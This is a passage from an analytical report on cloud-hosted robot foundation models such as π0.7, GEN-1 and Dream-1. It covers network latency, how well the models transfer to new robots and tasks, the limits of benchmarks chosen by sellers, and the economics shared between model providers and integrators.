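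They compared CloudEdgeVLA with VLASH, an earlier method that estimates where the robot will be when the movement starts. In simulation, with random delays of up to 40 steps, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 64% to 78% of attempts depending on the set of tasks, while VLASH never exceeded 6.4%. They also tried both on a real arm that picked up objects and put them down, with ten attempts at each setting:

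| Added round-trip delay | VLASH, static / dynamic task | CloudEdgeVLA, static / dynamic task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
| 400 ms | 60% / 30% | 90% / 90% |
| 1,000 ms | 0% / 0% | 80% / 70% |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but the gap at one second is too large to be chance. A customer can't add this design to a service that returns only finished movements, because the part that runs on the robot needs the cloud model's internal summary. The provider would have to build it in.

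Connections can also drop. Some early users had network trouble, but Physical Intelligence does not describe what the robots did. With a 200-millisecond delay and the settings above, a robot has 0.8 seconds of movements left when a new chunk arrives and 0.3 seconds left just before the next one is due. If the connection drops, the robot runs out of instructions in less than a second.

What happens next depends on software at the site. DexOS Lite, the program Dexmal supplies for the robot's side, plays back movements locally and repeats failed requests. With 0.3 seconds left and a round trip of 0.2 seconds, it has time for one retry at most. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (Nguyen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build a larger reserve, in which a cloud model predicts future positions and sends them ahead to a buffer near the robot. A local check limits how far the motion can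 stray as the predictions drift. In simulated tasks, this method cut idle time caused by network delays by more than 60% compared with waiting for each reply. But predictions made before the connection dropped can't account for anything that happened afterward, so a longer reserve is safest where little changes.

A mobile robot's connection quality also depends on its location. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) makes where the robot sends each request part of the plan, because the robot will have moved by the time the answer arrives. For example, a warehouse robot could send its request before turning into an aisle with poor reception.

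An arm that works from target positions can hold still when it runs out of movements from the server. If it is folding laundry, the pause delays the work by a few seconds and perhaps spoils a crease. But a wheel loader carrying a full bucket to a truck needs an onboard routine that can brake and make the load safe without the server. Whoever deploys the loader has to test that routine by deliberately cutting the connection.

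## How far one model carries over to new robots and tasks

Suppose the laundry replaces its two light arms with a pair of heavy industrial ones. The shirts are the same, but the new arms are longer, harder to move precisely, and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. Thousands of customers can share the cost of training a model if the old one still works after a change like this, or needs only an afternoon of new demonstrations, but few can if the laundry has to start again with a new model.

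### What "works on many robots" can mean

Companies use similar words for four different claims about how far a model carries over to new robots and tasks. The most modest is that one model can control all of the robots it was trained on. Physical Intelligence's π0 did this in 2024 with eight robots. Using one model saves the provider from maintaining eight, but it doesn't help a customer whose robot isn't among them.

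A company that offers quick fine-tuning claims that its model can adapt to a robot outside the training data, using some demonstrations the customer records on that robot. To support this claim, the company has to show that the customer needs much less data than it would to train a policy from scratch.

Zero-shot use on a new robot requires no demonstrations. But a new robot and a new task are separate problems. A model's training data may include the laundry's robot arms but no examples of them folding, or it may include many examples of folding by other arms.

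Reliable work at a customer's site is harder than any of these, because the robot has to handle whatever garments arrive, for weeks, without an engineer beside it.

A market for shared models could work without zero-shot use, since most businesses would be willing to spend a day recording demonstrations if the robot then did the job. Quick fine-tuning and reliability matter much more. The published experiments offer the strongest evidence for fine-tuning and the weakest for reliability.

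### Folding shirts on arms with no folding data

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model, also called π0.7, that folded T-shirts with two UR5e arms without any recordings of those arms folding laundry. The company had recorded T-shirt folding on a small two-armed robot, which is much lighter than the industrial UR5e arms. Operators of the small robot usually tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but π0.7 brought the UR5e's gripper straight down, which suits the longer arms better.

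π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold a shirt with the UR5e arms, and human operators controlling the same arms succeeded in 80.6%. The operators were ten of Physical Intelligence's most experienced. They had steered robots for an average of 375 hours but had never folded a shirt with these arms, and each made three attempts without practice. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot made all three folds to within five inches of the intended line and the finished shirt got full marks for quality.

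This result is impressive, but the test limits what the laundry can conclude from it. The shirts started flat on the table, the easy case that even a script can sometimes manage. Thirty attempts are also too few to establish a close match, because the operators' 24 successes mean their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The operators also had no chance to practice this task on these arms, and someone who had done it for a week would probably have done better.

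π0.7 had already trained on the two-armed UR5e, although Physical Intelligence calls it one of the least represented robots in the training data. A two-armed UR5e was also among the eight robots the company used for π0. The experiment therefore shows that the model can perform a task it learned on one robot with another robot it had trained on for other tasks. A customer whose robot arms were never in the training data faces a harder problem.

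The 80% result also took more computing power than running π0.7 alone. A second model generated pictures of what the table should look like at the end of each step, and π0.7 worked toward them. Generating each set took 1.25 seconds on four H100 processors. A hosted service can share this hardware among customers, but it still adds to the cost.

Physical Intelligence ran easier transfers too, and compared π0.7 with its two previous models:

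| Task | Robot in the task's training data | Robot in the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small two-armed robot | All three models did well |
| Putting a bag in a backpack, stacking food containers | Two UR5e arms | Small two-armed robot | π0.5 did badly; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Putting shirts in a grocery bag | Small two-armed robot | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than the others |
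| Folding towels and T-shirts | Small two-armed robot | Two UR5e arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with generated pictures |

The newer models worked across bigger differences between robots. In the grocery-bag task, the small robot needs one arm to hold the bag open while the other puts the shirt in. π0.7 did the task with one arm on the UR5e, which can reach in from above. This is good evidence that the model isn't just replaying the movements of the robot that supplied the data. All the robots in these tests were arms with two-fingered grippers, though, so the results provide little evidence about robots with legs or five-fingered hands.

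### Specialist performance and unfamiliar jobs

Until recently, the best results on difficult tasks came from models trained further on a single task. Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train such models to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes. The company reports that π0.7 matched these models' success rates without fine-tuning for each task, and sometimes finished more items per hour.

For a customer, that would mean one general model could replace several fine-tuned ones. But π0.7 learned partly from the specialists, so someone had to train a specialist for espresso before the general model could make espresso as well as one. The specialists' attempts went into its training data, labeled for speed, quality and mistakes, so that it could learn from both good and bad attempts and still be prompted to produce good ones. A version trained without recordings of robots working on their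 own did worse on all of these tasks.

There is probably no such specialist for the customer's job. Physical Intelligence says success rates are often above 90% for familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. A robot that handles thirty shirts an hour with an 80% success rate would fail on six of them. That is far from a finished product, but it may be a very good starting point for fine-tuning.

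Longer tasks are harder. When Physical Intelligence told π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions like "open the air fryer". The company then used several of these coaching sessions to train a separate model that gives the instructions, so the robot could do the task on its own. In tests on five tasks, the model's instructions worked about as well as live coaching.

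Coaching a robot by talking to it could make adaptation cheaper for an integrator, because it takes less skill than steering two robot arms. But coaching works only if the robot can already carry out each instruction. For example, telling a laundry robot to "pick up the collar" won't help if it can't grip a wet collar.

It is also hard to tell how new the air-fryer task was. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some related material in a public dataset. The company acknowledges that with so much training data, it can't always determine whether a task is unseen. This matters less to a customer than to a scientist, because a customer benefits if the training data contains something close to most jobs, whether or not that counts as generalization.

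One experiment supports the economic case for broad data more directly. Physical Intelligence trained one version of its model without the fifth of its robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a randomly chosen fifth. On short, unfamiliar tasks, the first did substantially worse than the original model, while the second did about as well. A laundry can record thousands of hours of folding but can't easily record cooking, cleaning and packing as well. A company that pools data from many kinds of work therefore has an advantage that individual customers would find expensive to copy.

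### An hour of robot data

Generalist's GEN-1 is a better test of quick fine-tuning because its base version had no robot data at all. In each experiment, Generalist had to adapt the model to a robot and a task at the same time, and it used about one hour of robot data. It compared the result with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining, meaning none of the general training that comes before fine-tuning:

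| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The widely repeated rise from 64% to 99% matches the average of these three tasks, so the result is much narrower than it sounds when quoted alone.

The rise in success rate from 19% to 64% is more useful for judging whether customers should share a model. Both versions have the GEN-0 design, but only the one that reached 64% was pretrained. This is strong evidence that pretraining on people's physical work can greatly reduce how much data a robot company has to collect itself.

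Generalist achieved the further rise to 99% with more pretraining data and computing power, but also with reinforcement learning, guidance from people, and new methods for running the model. An integrator may have to do some of that work for its own task, or pay for it. A customer may therefore achieve less with an hour of robot data than Generalist's researchers did.

Generalist also let the robots run for long periods without intervention. They folded 86 T-shirts, 200 boxes and packed more than 1,800 sets of blocks, each in an unbroken run. Such runs put a limit on the failure rate. If a robot fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is

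(1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1.5%, a run of 200 boxes without a failure would happen only about one time in twenty, so the run suggests a rate below about 1.5%. The same calculation for 86 shirts gives a limit of 3.4%, which at thirty shirts an hour could still mean about one spoiled shirt an hour. Both limits assume that Generalist didn't publish the best of many runs.

GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with roughly 34 for both GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. Speed matters for a shared model because, for most jobs, factories would reject a reliable general method that took three times as long as a specialized one.

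Generalist says that some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs would need more than 99%. It does not say how many tasks it tried. Three successes out of four would suggest that GEN-1 is broadly capable, while three out of forty would mean that it was unlikely to suit any given customer's job.

华尔街见闻 reports that in July 2026 Generalist connected GEN-1 to five-fingered hands, an electric screwdriver, a whisk and about 9,000 modified versions of a standard gripper. That is a far greater variety than Physical Intelligence used in its transfer tests. A buyer would still want to know how well the model used each one.

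### Learning from one demonstration

GEN-1.5 needs even less data. Generalist tested it on ten short tasks, including opening jars, handling zippers and taking money out of a wallet. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

Generalist then raised the average to 83% with five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and ten adjustments to the weights. In another test, a single adjustment using one minute of data gave 66.5% on a task the model hadn't trained on. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of adjustments, so a first attempt with this method would take almost no computing.

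Most useful jobs consist of several short actions. If a job has five steps, and each step succeeds independently with probability s, the whole job succeeds with probability s⁵:

- At 59% per step, the job succeeds about 7% of the time.
- At 83%, it succeeds about 39% of the time.
- At 99%, it succeeds about 95% of the time.

The robot may do better than this if it can recover from mistakes, which GEN-1.5 sometimes does. GEN-1.5 can also join two demonstrations. Given separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and taking out money, it performed both in sequence and added the movements between them. But a 59% success rate on short actions isn't evidence that the robot would fold a shirt in a laundry.

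The demonstration also has to stay in the model's 30-second window, so a 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for what the robot has recently seen. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* points out that this kind of learning is temporary because the weights stay the same. The laundry could save the demonstration and reuse it each morning, but lasting improvements would require fine-tuning.

There is disagreement about how much of the model's success comes from the demonstration and how much from its earlier training. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, is cautiously optimistic, but according to 华尔街见闻 he warns that success from one example depends on how far the task is from the training data. If the training data includes thousands of similar zippers, the demonstration may only indicate which familiar action to perform. Testing the same model with a written instruction instead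 of a demonstration would help separate these explanations.

Generalist says it didn't deliberately put the test tasks into the training data. For the task of sweeping a block into a bowl, it searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes and found nothing very similar to the robot's use of a dustpan. This makes it less likely that the robot was simply copying an example from its training data. But a search of written descriptions can miss a similar movement made during a different task, such as moving cake with a spatula.

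Given Fan's warning, a company choosing a model can't assume that 59% applies to its own task. The result could be much better if the task is close to ordinary household or warehouse work, or close to zero if it involves an unusual machine that only a few factories own.

### Dream-1 on robots it had never controlled

Dream Labs makes the boldest claim about new robots, offering Dream-1 for robots, tasks and places absent from its training data. Before founding the company, its researchers adapted an earlier model, DreamZero, to a two-armed robot called the YAM with 30 minutes of data from that robot. DreamZero could then do tasks for which it had no examples. With Dream-1, the company is trying to make a model work on a new robot without any data from that robot.

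The model is easier to use on different robots because it specifies where each gripper should go and whether it should open or close. Software at the customer's site then calculates how to bend the joints, so a robot with six joints per arm and a robot with seven can follow the same instruction.

*机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (吕, 2026) notes that Dream-1 does not plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail when there are obstacles, when a joint reaches its limit, or when a robot's geometry is very different. In the laundry, the gripper might have a clear route to a shirt while the elbow hits a shelf. It is also unclear how much the common format helps. Physical Intelligence compared gripper positions with joint positions for its earlier models and found no substantial difference in how well tasks transferred between robots.

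Dream-1 covers only robots with two arms and parallel grippers, which have two fingers that close toward each other. It does not handle walking, driving around, hands with several fingers, or control of a whole humanoid body. It still covers many robots, including many of the cheap ones that Dream Labs expects to sell in large numbers. But a model for "any robot" in this sense would not be useful to Actor, because its wheel loader has a bucket rather than grippers.

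Dream Labs shows the model controlling 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation, with up to five attempts for each, and real robots in another 21 clips, including the PR2, a research robot from 18 years ago. The company used no data from these particular robots. They cover a much wider range of machines than the π0.7 experiments did.

However, Dream Labs labels the simulated attempts as "picked", so five good clips could come from five attempts or from five hundred. The clips show that the model can sometimes control these robots, which is scientifically interesting, but the laundry can't tell from them how often the model would fold a shirt.

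Dream Labs has also published an average score of 59% per task, at nearly one-sixteenth the cost per attempt of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to 吕. GEN-1.5's figure is also 59%, but it comes from different tests. 吕 cautions against reading the benchmark score as a success rate in a factory or home. Scores can also give credit for partly finished work. In Physical Intelligence's shirt test, for example, the human operators averaged 91% of the available points but successfully finished only 81% of the shirts.

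Dream Labs offers a separate fine-tuning service, sensibly acknowledging that many customers will still have to supply demonstrations. The service also means that the company's business doesn't depend on the most ambitious version of its claim.

### Tests chosen by the seller

Almost all of these results come from companies that sell the models, on tasks the companies chose. This selection can mislead customers even when every number is correct. If a model's success rates across forty tasks range from 5% to 99% and the company shows only the best three, a customer with a typical task will get a lower success rate than the ones shown.

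A high success rate on one task is weak evidence about another because small differences between tasks matter so much in robotics. Citing its work with Telexistence, which puts robots in shops, Amazon's cloud business AWS says that teaching a robot to pick up a rice ball is nothing like teaching it to bag a bottle of tea. The two jobs are practically the same to a shop assistant, but a robot has to avoid crushing the soft rice ball in one and handle a heavy bottle and a floppy bag in the other.

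Outside testing would help, but it is expensive and hard to organize. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton recalls running a competition for robots that find and move household objects. Unlike a test of chatbots, it needed either large-scale simulation or hardware. Organizers also had to persuade other researchers to take part, which is difficult if the tasks are too easy or if nobody can do them. The Toyota Research Institute, introducing *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, also describes real-world evaluation as a problem that limits progress and understanding.

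Testing in simulation is cheaper than testing on real robots, and it lets researchers test every model on the same scenes. But Nvidia warns that most existing benchmarks draw their training and test scenes from the same visual source. A model can therefore score well on the benchmark because it recognizes the table and lighting, but do badly in a real kitchen.

On a simulated benchmark from Nvidia, π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts (6.4%) in one group of tasks and 1 of 220 in another. A later version, π0-FAST, succeeded in 98 of 420 and 14 of 220. Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6 did better than π0 but worse than π0-FAST, so there is no obvious sign that Nvidia designed the test to favor its own model. The models' ranking also closely matches their ranking on RoboArena, which uses real robots.

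π0 is more than two years old, so these figures don't describe the models that customers can now reach through an API. They do show how different a model can look when someone else chooses the tasks. Physical Intelligence had introduced π0 with robots folding laundry and clearing tables, and nobody watching those videos would have guessed 6.4%.

The startup Robocurve wants to provide independent tests on real robots. According to its profile at Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage startups, it has released an open-source testing framework and completed a pilot in which it scored a frontier model on a robot. Buyers need organizations like this, but for now Robocurve's connection with Dream-1 is as a beta tester. Dream Labs's announcement includes a clip from Robocurve's San Francisco site, in which the robot's task is to stand three bottles upright. Because the seller chose to present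 the clip, it isn't an independent evaluation, even though Robocurve supplied the robot.

### What outsiders can test for themselves

API access weakens the objection about sellers' tests, since customers of Physical Intelligence and Dream Labs can run the models on their own robots. A laundry, for example, can test a model on its own shirts instead of relying on box-folding results to predict how well it will fold them.

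To show with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, the laundry would need about 300 successes without a failure, which takes ten hours at two minutes per shirt. Detecting a very unreliable robot is quicker, since one that spoils one shirt in five will usually spoil at least one of the first ten. The staff should decide beforehand what counts as a good fold, and should count the attempts that someone interrupted. They should also repeat the test with new kinds of garments, since folding 300 identical white shirts would be weak evidence that the robot can fold other clothes.

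Some companies will need a more elaborate setup. Telexistence and AWS built a complete system for selecting data, fine-tuning DreamZero and evaluating the results on shop tasks. AWS sells the computing that such a system uses, so it has a reason to recommend one. But Telexistence is an experienced robot company, and its decision to build an evaluation system suggests that it still had a lot of work to do after downloading a capable model.

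Customers can test a model to decide whether to buy it, but they can't easily establish how well it carries over to many robots, because each customer usually has one type of robot and one job. Customers who get good results may publish a video, but the others will probably cancel their subscriptions and say nothing, so a collection of customer stories could be as selective as a seller's own demonstrations.

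A better experiment would test about ten different robots on the same tasks. For each robot, the testers would give the shared model one hour of demonstrations and train another policy from scratch on the same hour. They would also try the shared model with no demonstrations. If the shared model performed much better than the policies trained from scratch on eight or nine of the robots, including some with unusual hands, the case for a common model would be very strong. If it did so only on arms similar to those in its training data, each family of robots might end up with its own model.

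Outsiders have begun to do parts of this work. The startup Robocurve has released *dreamzero-yam-molmoact2*, a version of DreamZero adapted to the YAM, the type of robot that DreamZero's developers had used in their 30-minute experiment. Robocurve used eight high-end processors to train it on 5,145 recordings of tasks such as moving blocks, packing boxes and plugging in charging cables. Robocurve may have used all the recordings it had, so the comparison doesn't show that it needed far more data than DreamZero's developers used. It could test this by training separately on 30 minutes of recordings, five hours and the full set, then counting how many boxes the robot packs in each case.

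## How work and revenue divide between model providers and integrators

Even if a hosted model passes the laundry's own test on its shirts, someone still has to mount the arms, keep staff clear of them, and deal with the shirts the robots mishandle. The case for a market of integrators assumes that companies other than the model provider are suited to this work and can earn enough from it to stay in business.

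### The jobs in a deployment

With an API like Physical Intelligence's, the provider does almost all the work of training and running the model. Most other jobs stay with whoever did them before.

| Job | In the laundry | Who does it when the model comes through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Shirts only, or towels too | Integrator and customer |
| Hardware | Arms, grippers, cameras | Robot maker or integrator |
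| Data collection | Recording good folds | Integrator |
| Training | Fine-tuning on the recordings | Provider |
| Running the model | Turning images into movements | Provider |
| Site equipment | Table, lights, link to the order system | Integrator |
| Safety | Emergency stops, keeping people clear | Integrator and robot maker |
| Monitoring | Noticing and correcting bad folds | Integrator |
| Repair | A worn gripper, or a weakness in the base model | Integrator for the machine, provider for the base model |

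Training is the job small companies were least able to do, but it isn't most of the work. In *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, Asplund interviews Xia, whose company sells arms and developer kits to hundreds of robotics teams. Xia says some teams needed four or five engineers for five to six months to build a first system that could collect data. They bought cameras from four companies because they didn't know which would work. When something failed, the fault could be in a camera, a capture card or an operating system they had modified themselves. Xia's kits are meant to spare teams this trouble, so he has a reason to emphasize it, but teams using a hosted model would still have to fix faults like these.

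Site equipment includes software as well as tables and lights. Xia gives the example of a logistics company that stores and ships goods for other businesses. Whichever model the robots use, the installer has to connect them to the company's systems and find out what they will move or pack and how many people and workstations are involved.

Responsibility for safety is harder to assign, because a provider can change how a robot moves by updating its hosted model, without anyone at the site touching the robot. The Next Web's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* reports that Europe's Machinery Regulation will cover machines with "self-evolving behaviour" from January 20, 2027. Providers can't expect to leave safety entirely to others. Sacra, which researches private companies, lists liability for accidents among the risks in its profile of Physical Intelligence.

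Physical Intelligence names 18 companies that have used its models, counting close partners and early API users, and also mentions an unnamed dairy business. It has described the work of only four of them.

| Role | Companies |
|---|---|
| Builds robots for other developers | Almond |
| Builds robots and runs them at customers' sites | Ultra, Weave |
| Deploys autonomous heavy machinery | Actor |
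| Farming, judging by the name | AgRobotics, the unnamed dairy business |
| Food, judging by the name | Chef Robotics, CloudChef |
| Role not described | Argon Robotics, Deft, Dream Machines, Formic, Foundry, Frontier Machines, General Instinct, Intuition.dev, Omakase, robot.com, Yondu |

Three of the four take a model and a machine into a particular line of work, such as laundry or order packing. None of the four is a traditional integrator, which buys an arm from a catalog and programs it for one factory. Xia says he was surprised to see the same thing among Anvil's customers, most of whom he calls "solutions companies". These companies collect data at their customers' sites and learn what goes wrong there, which he considers their main protection against competitors.

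### How Weave and Ultra handle failures

At a San Francisco laundromat, Weave's robots fold customers' clothes, including long-sleeved shirts, shorts and pants in many sizes and fabrics. When a fold is going badly, one of Weave's remote specialists takes over so that the customer still gets a properly folded garment.

Weave compared how often two versions of π0.6 needed this help. Both were fine-tuned for Weave's robots, but Physical Intelligence had included Weave's recordings in the pretraining of only one. That version had 42% fewer episodes of two or more missed grasps in a row and needed half as many interventions per load.

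The API workflow uses customers' recordings for fine-tuning, so an ordinary customer may not get the same benefit as Weave did.

Ultra's robots pack online orders at existing workstations in customers' warehouses. In one continuous recording, a robot running π0.6 worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If autonomy means the share of time without human control, as it does in Weave's chart, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra's remote team steps in when the model makes a mistake, and recordings of these interventions become training data for the next version.

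Ultra also divides its task into smaller instructions so that it can adapt the robot to customers with different packing routines. It found π0.6 better than earlier models at following these instructions and recovering from unusual problems. Adding Ultra's data to the pretraining helped the robot pack more items per hour, just as adding Weave's data had reduced interventions for Weave.

No warehouse would accept a packing robot that left 3.6% of its work undone. The robot can be a useful product if a person is on call to help it, and supplying that person is a large part of what an integrator sells. The economics depend on how many robots one person can look after. If each robot needs help 3.6% of the time, independently of the others, ten robots will keep one person busy for about a third of a shift, and two or more will need help at once about 5% of the time. With twenty robots, the share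 of time when two or more need help rises to 16%, leaving some idle while they wait.

Remote help could eventually become a business of its own. Interconnects predicted a market in which people on the other side of the world charge a small fee to rescue stuck home robots. Such a market would let a small integrator offer support at night without hiring a night shift. But Ultra has good reasons to keep the work in-house, because its remote staff see customers' orders and learn where the robot fails.

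### What the model costs beside labor and hardware

Physical Intelligence has not set a standard price per robot, according to Sacra, but Dream Labs charges from $3 an hour for its API. At that rate, API fees for a robot that works 2,000 hours a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) would be $6,000.

*Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a much lower price for the same API, "as little as 75 cents an hour", which would be $1,500 a year. It doesn't explain the figure. It may be a discount for large customers, or the cost per robot when four share a server, but these are guesses. Dream Labs' page and 吕's report both give $3 an hour, so that is the safer figure for a budget.

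*San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs* (Compton, 2026) gives a rough guide to the cost of labor. The startup wanted people to take four-legged robots along test routes in the city and did not require experience in robotics. Folding and packing are different jobs, and employers pay taxes and benefits on top of wages, but $20 an hour is a reasonable round number for work that needs little training.

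Robot hardware has become cheap. Dream Labs says a capable two-armed setup costs $2,000. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes a sturdier setup with one industrial-grade arm, two cameras and the equipment to steer the arm, which cost just under €5,000 before tax and computing. A similar tabletop system that Plappert worked on at OpenAI around 2020 cost roughly ten times as much.

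| Item | Cost over 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Worker at $20 an hour | $40,000 |
| Dream API at $3 an hour | $6,000 |
| Dream API at 75 cents an hour | $1,500 |
| Remote help for 3.6% of the time, at $20 an hour | $1,440 |
| Two-armed setup, bought once | $2,000 |

With the API at $3, a robot as fast as the worker would save about $30,500 in its first year. At half the speed, it would do $20,000 worth of work and save about $10,500. At a quarter of the speed, it would barely break even. Speed matters much more than the model's price. Cutting the API price from $3 to 75 cents saves $4,500, while getting a half-speed robot up to full speed is worth $20,000.

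These savings don't include the cost of engineering. Xia's four or five engineers working for five or six months amount to 20 to 30 engineer-months. At $12,500 per engineer-month, that costs $250,000 to $375,000, or the first-year savings from 24 to 36 half-speed robots. No single laundry would pay that to automate one folding table, but a company that installs the same folding robot in fifty laundries might. This is the best economic argument for specialized integrators, and it also explains why Ultra talks about scaling toward hundreds of deployments of one kind of workstation.

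Failures add another cost, which grows with speed. Dexmal, whose service Li describes, says robots using the service place more than 1,200 parcels an hour on a conveyor, with an overall success rate above 99%. Li does not say whether a single robot achieves this rate. At exactly 1,200 parcels an hour and 99% success, 12 parcels fail every hour, or one every five minutes.

Someone has to handle those 12 parcels. If each takes 30 seconds to pick up and put back, the work takes six minutes an hour and costs $2 at the wage above. If each takes two minutes, perhaps because the parcel has jammed under a guard, the cost is $8 an hour, more than twice the list price of Dream Labs' model. The worker also has to be within reach of the conveyor. Ultra's remote staff can steer a robot to fix a packing mistake, but they can't retrieve a parcel that has fallen behind the machine.

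At a 99.9% success rate, the robot would fail on one or two parcels an hour, and one person could look after several conveyors. Xia's target for production work is 99.99%, or one failure in a typical shift. He estimates that today's models succeed 80% to 95% of the time, and Koetsier reports 80% for Dream-1 on simple pick-and-place tasks. At Dexmal's pace, 80% would mean 240 failures an hour, and the worker would do better to load the conveyor by hand.

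### Who keeps the profit

If the robot saves the laundry $10,500 a year, the provider, the integrator and the laundry will each want a share. The provider could raise its price from $3 to about $8 an hour before the half-speed robot stopped saving money, but that would leave nothing to pay for the integrator's engineering. How much the provider can charge depends on how easily the integrator could replace it.

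Demonstrations are the easiest thing for an integrator to move to a new provider. Dexmal accepts recordings in LeRobot v3, a widely used format, so an integrator that already stores its data this way can reuse the same recordings. But it can't take a fine-tuned model that exists only on the old provider's servers, so it would have to fine-tune again, repeat its tests and work through a new set of failures.

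Suppose this takes one engineer a month, or $12,500. If the new provider charges 75 cents instead of $3, the integrator saves $4,500 a year per robot, so a fleet of three would recover the cost within a year. A company with fifty robots would save $225,000 a year. A provider that isn't clearly better than its rivals therefore can't charge much more than they do.

Contract terms could limit which recordings an integrator can take to another provider. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, but let them use those outputs to fine-tune models within OpenAI's service. If a robot model provider had a similar clause, the integrator could probably still take recordings of people steering the robot. It might not be able to take recordings of the robot working under the hosted model, because the robot's movements are the model's outputs.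 After a year of operation, those recordings could be the integrator's most valuable data, since they show how the robot fails on real garments.

The provider also wants these recordings. Dream Labs hopes for a cycle in which useful robots generate data that improves the model, and the better model makes the next robot useful sooner. Weave's experiment shows that including a customer's data in pretraining can help that customer. The same data may also help a rival laundry company that rents the model, so Weave could be giving up part of its future lead in exchange for fewer interventions today.

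Sacra points out that releasing open models does not automatically give Physical Intelligence the right to its customers' training data. Before uploading anything, an integrator should find out whether the provider may use the recordings in pretraining, whether competitors will get the resulting model, and what happens to the data if the contract ends. A large integrator could reasonably ask for a lower price in return for its data, but a small one on a waitlist has little bargaining power.

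The integrator's customers would find it harder to leave. A laundry that wanted to replace Weave would need new robots, new staff training and another company's remote specialists, and the replacement might fold worse for the first few months. Integrators may therefore keep more of the profit than the providers' valuations suggest. Physical Intelligence pays for research, demonstrations, computing and engineers to support many kinds of hardware, and Sacra doubts that the company can count on the high margins of a software business.

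A model developer can avoid depending on integrators by deploying its models itself. Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* reports more than 60 paying customers, and the company is working with Nvidia and Foxconn to put its model on two-armed robots that assemble Nvidia hardware. Skild reached $100 million in annualized revenue within ten months of its first commercial deployment. According to The Next Web, it has hundreds of robots in operation.

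Even if "hundreds" means 999, Skild's revenue comes to more than $100,000 a year per robot, over sixteen times the cost of using Dream API for a robot full-time. That revenue may include setup fees and other work, so it isn't a price for renting a model, but it suggests that customers pay far more for something close to a finished job. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Skild's co-founder Abhinav Gupta expects robotics to take off one deployment at a time.

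This is the best evidence against a clean split between providers and integrators. Deploying a model takes substantial, site-specific work, as the October thesis requires, but nothing prevents a well-funded provider from hiring people to do it. A provider might build its own deployment business in the one or two most profitable fields and leave the others to its API customers.

Dream Labs challenges the integrator's role by trying to eliminate most of the setup work. It expects consumers and small teams to be the first big group of buyers, because a large business will buy a robot only if it beats a person on cost, speed or reliability. A hobbyist who connects a $2,000 pair of arms to an API doesn't need an integrator, and may be happy with a robot that succeeds four times out of five. Koetsier expects the company's fine-tuning service to reduce integration fees in factories too. It might,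 but those fees also cover the safety guards, the order system and the person who picks up the parcels.

### General Robotics and Covariant

General Robotics sells to companies that struggle to turn a capable model into a working installation. In *General Robotics, led by Microsoft vets*, Bishop (2026) describes its platform, GRID, as automating much of the engineering that stops robots from moving beyond pilot projects. The company says it has cut setup from a month to hours. It has about a dozen customers and revenue in the millions of dollars, which is small but more than Physical Intelligence had in October.

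*Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that General Robotics cut robot training time by 99%. That would reduce a working month of 160 hours to less than two hours, so the two reports are roughly consistent. If other companies can get similar results, the $250,000 engineering bill in the earlier example would shrink, and an integrator could make money with far fewer than 24 robots. But its competitors could buy the same tool, so customers would probably get much of the saving through lower prices.

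Covariant tried to sell a shared robot model well before the current APIs. It grew out of research at Berkeley and focused on picking items in warehouses. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, once expected it to lead a shift from companies that build one excellent product to companies that reach 90% or 99% of that performance on many similar tasks. He later concluded that Covariant and two other Bay Area startups, Ambi and Dexterity, had been too early. In August 2024, Amazon hired Covariant's founders and licensed its models.

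Covariant had strong researchers and a sensible market but still didn't become the supplier that other robotics companies build on, which is a warning for providers. According to Interconnects, the newer companies would end up much the same if, after five years, they had sold only to universities and manufacturers. Early uses of Physical Intelligence's model already include a wheel loader, a laundromat and a dairy business, a wider range of work than warehouse picking. It is still unknown whether enough of these early users will become paying customers.

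### The comparison with GPT-3

OpenAI opened an API for GPT-3 in June 2020, also with a waitlist, and dropped the waitlist in November 2021. Customers could build on a model they could never have afforded to train, and they found many uses OpenAI hadn't planned. Xia expects robotics to follow the same course. He counts five to eight leading language models and many more companies that build products on them for fields such as accounting and customer support. He argues that a model that is fairly good at everything leaves room for someone to make it excellent at one job.

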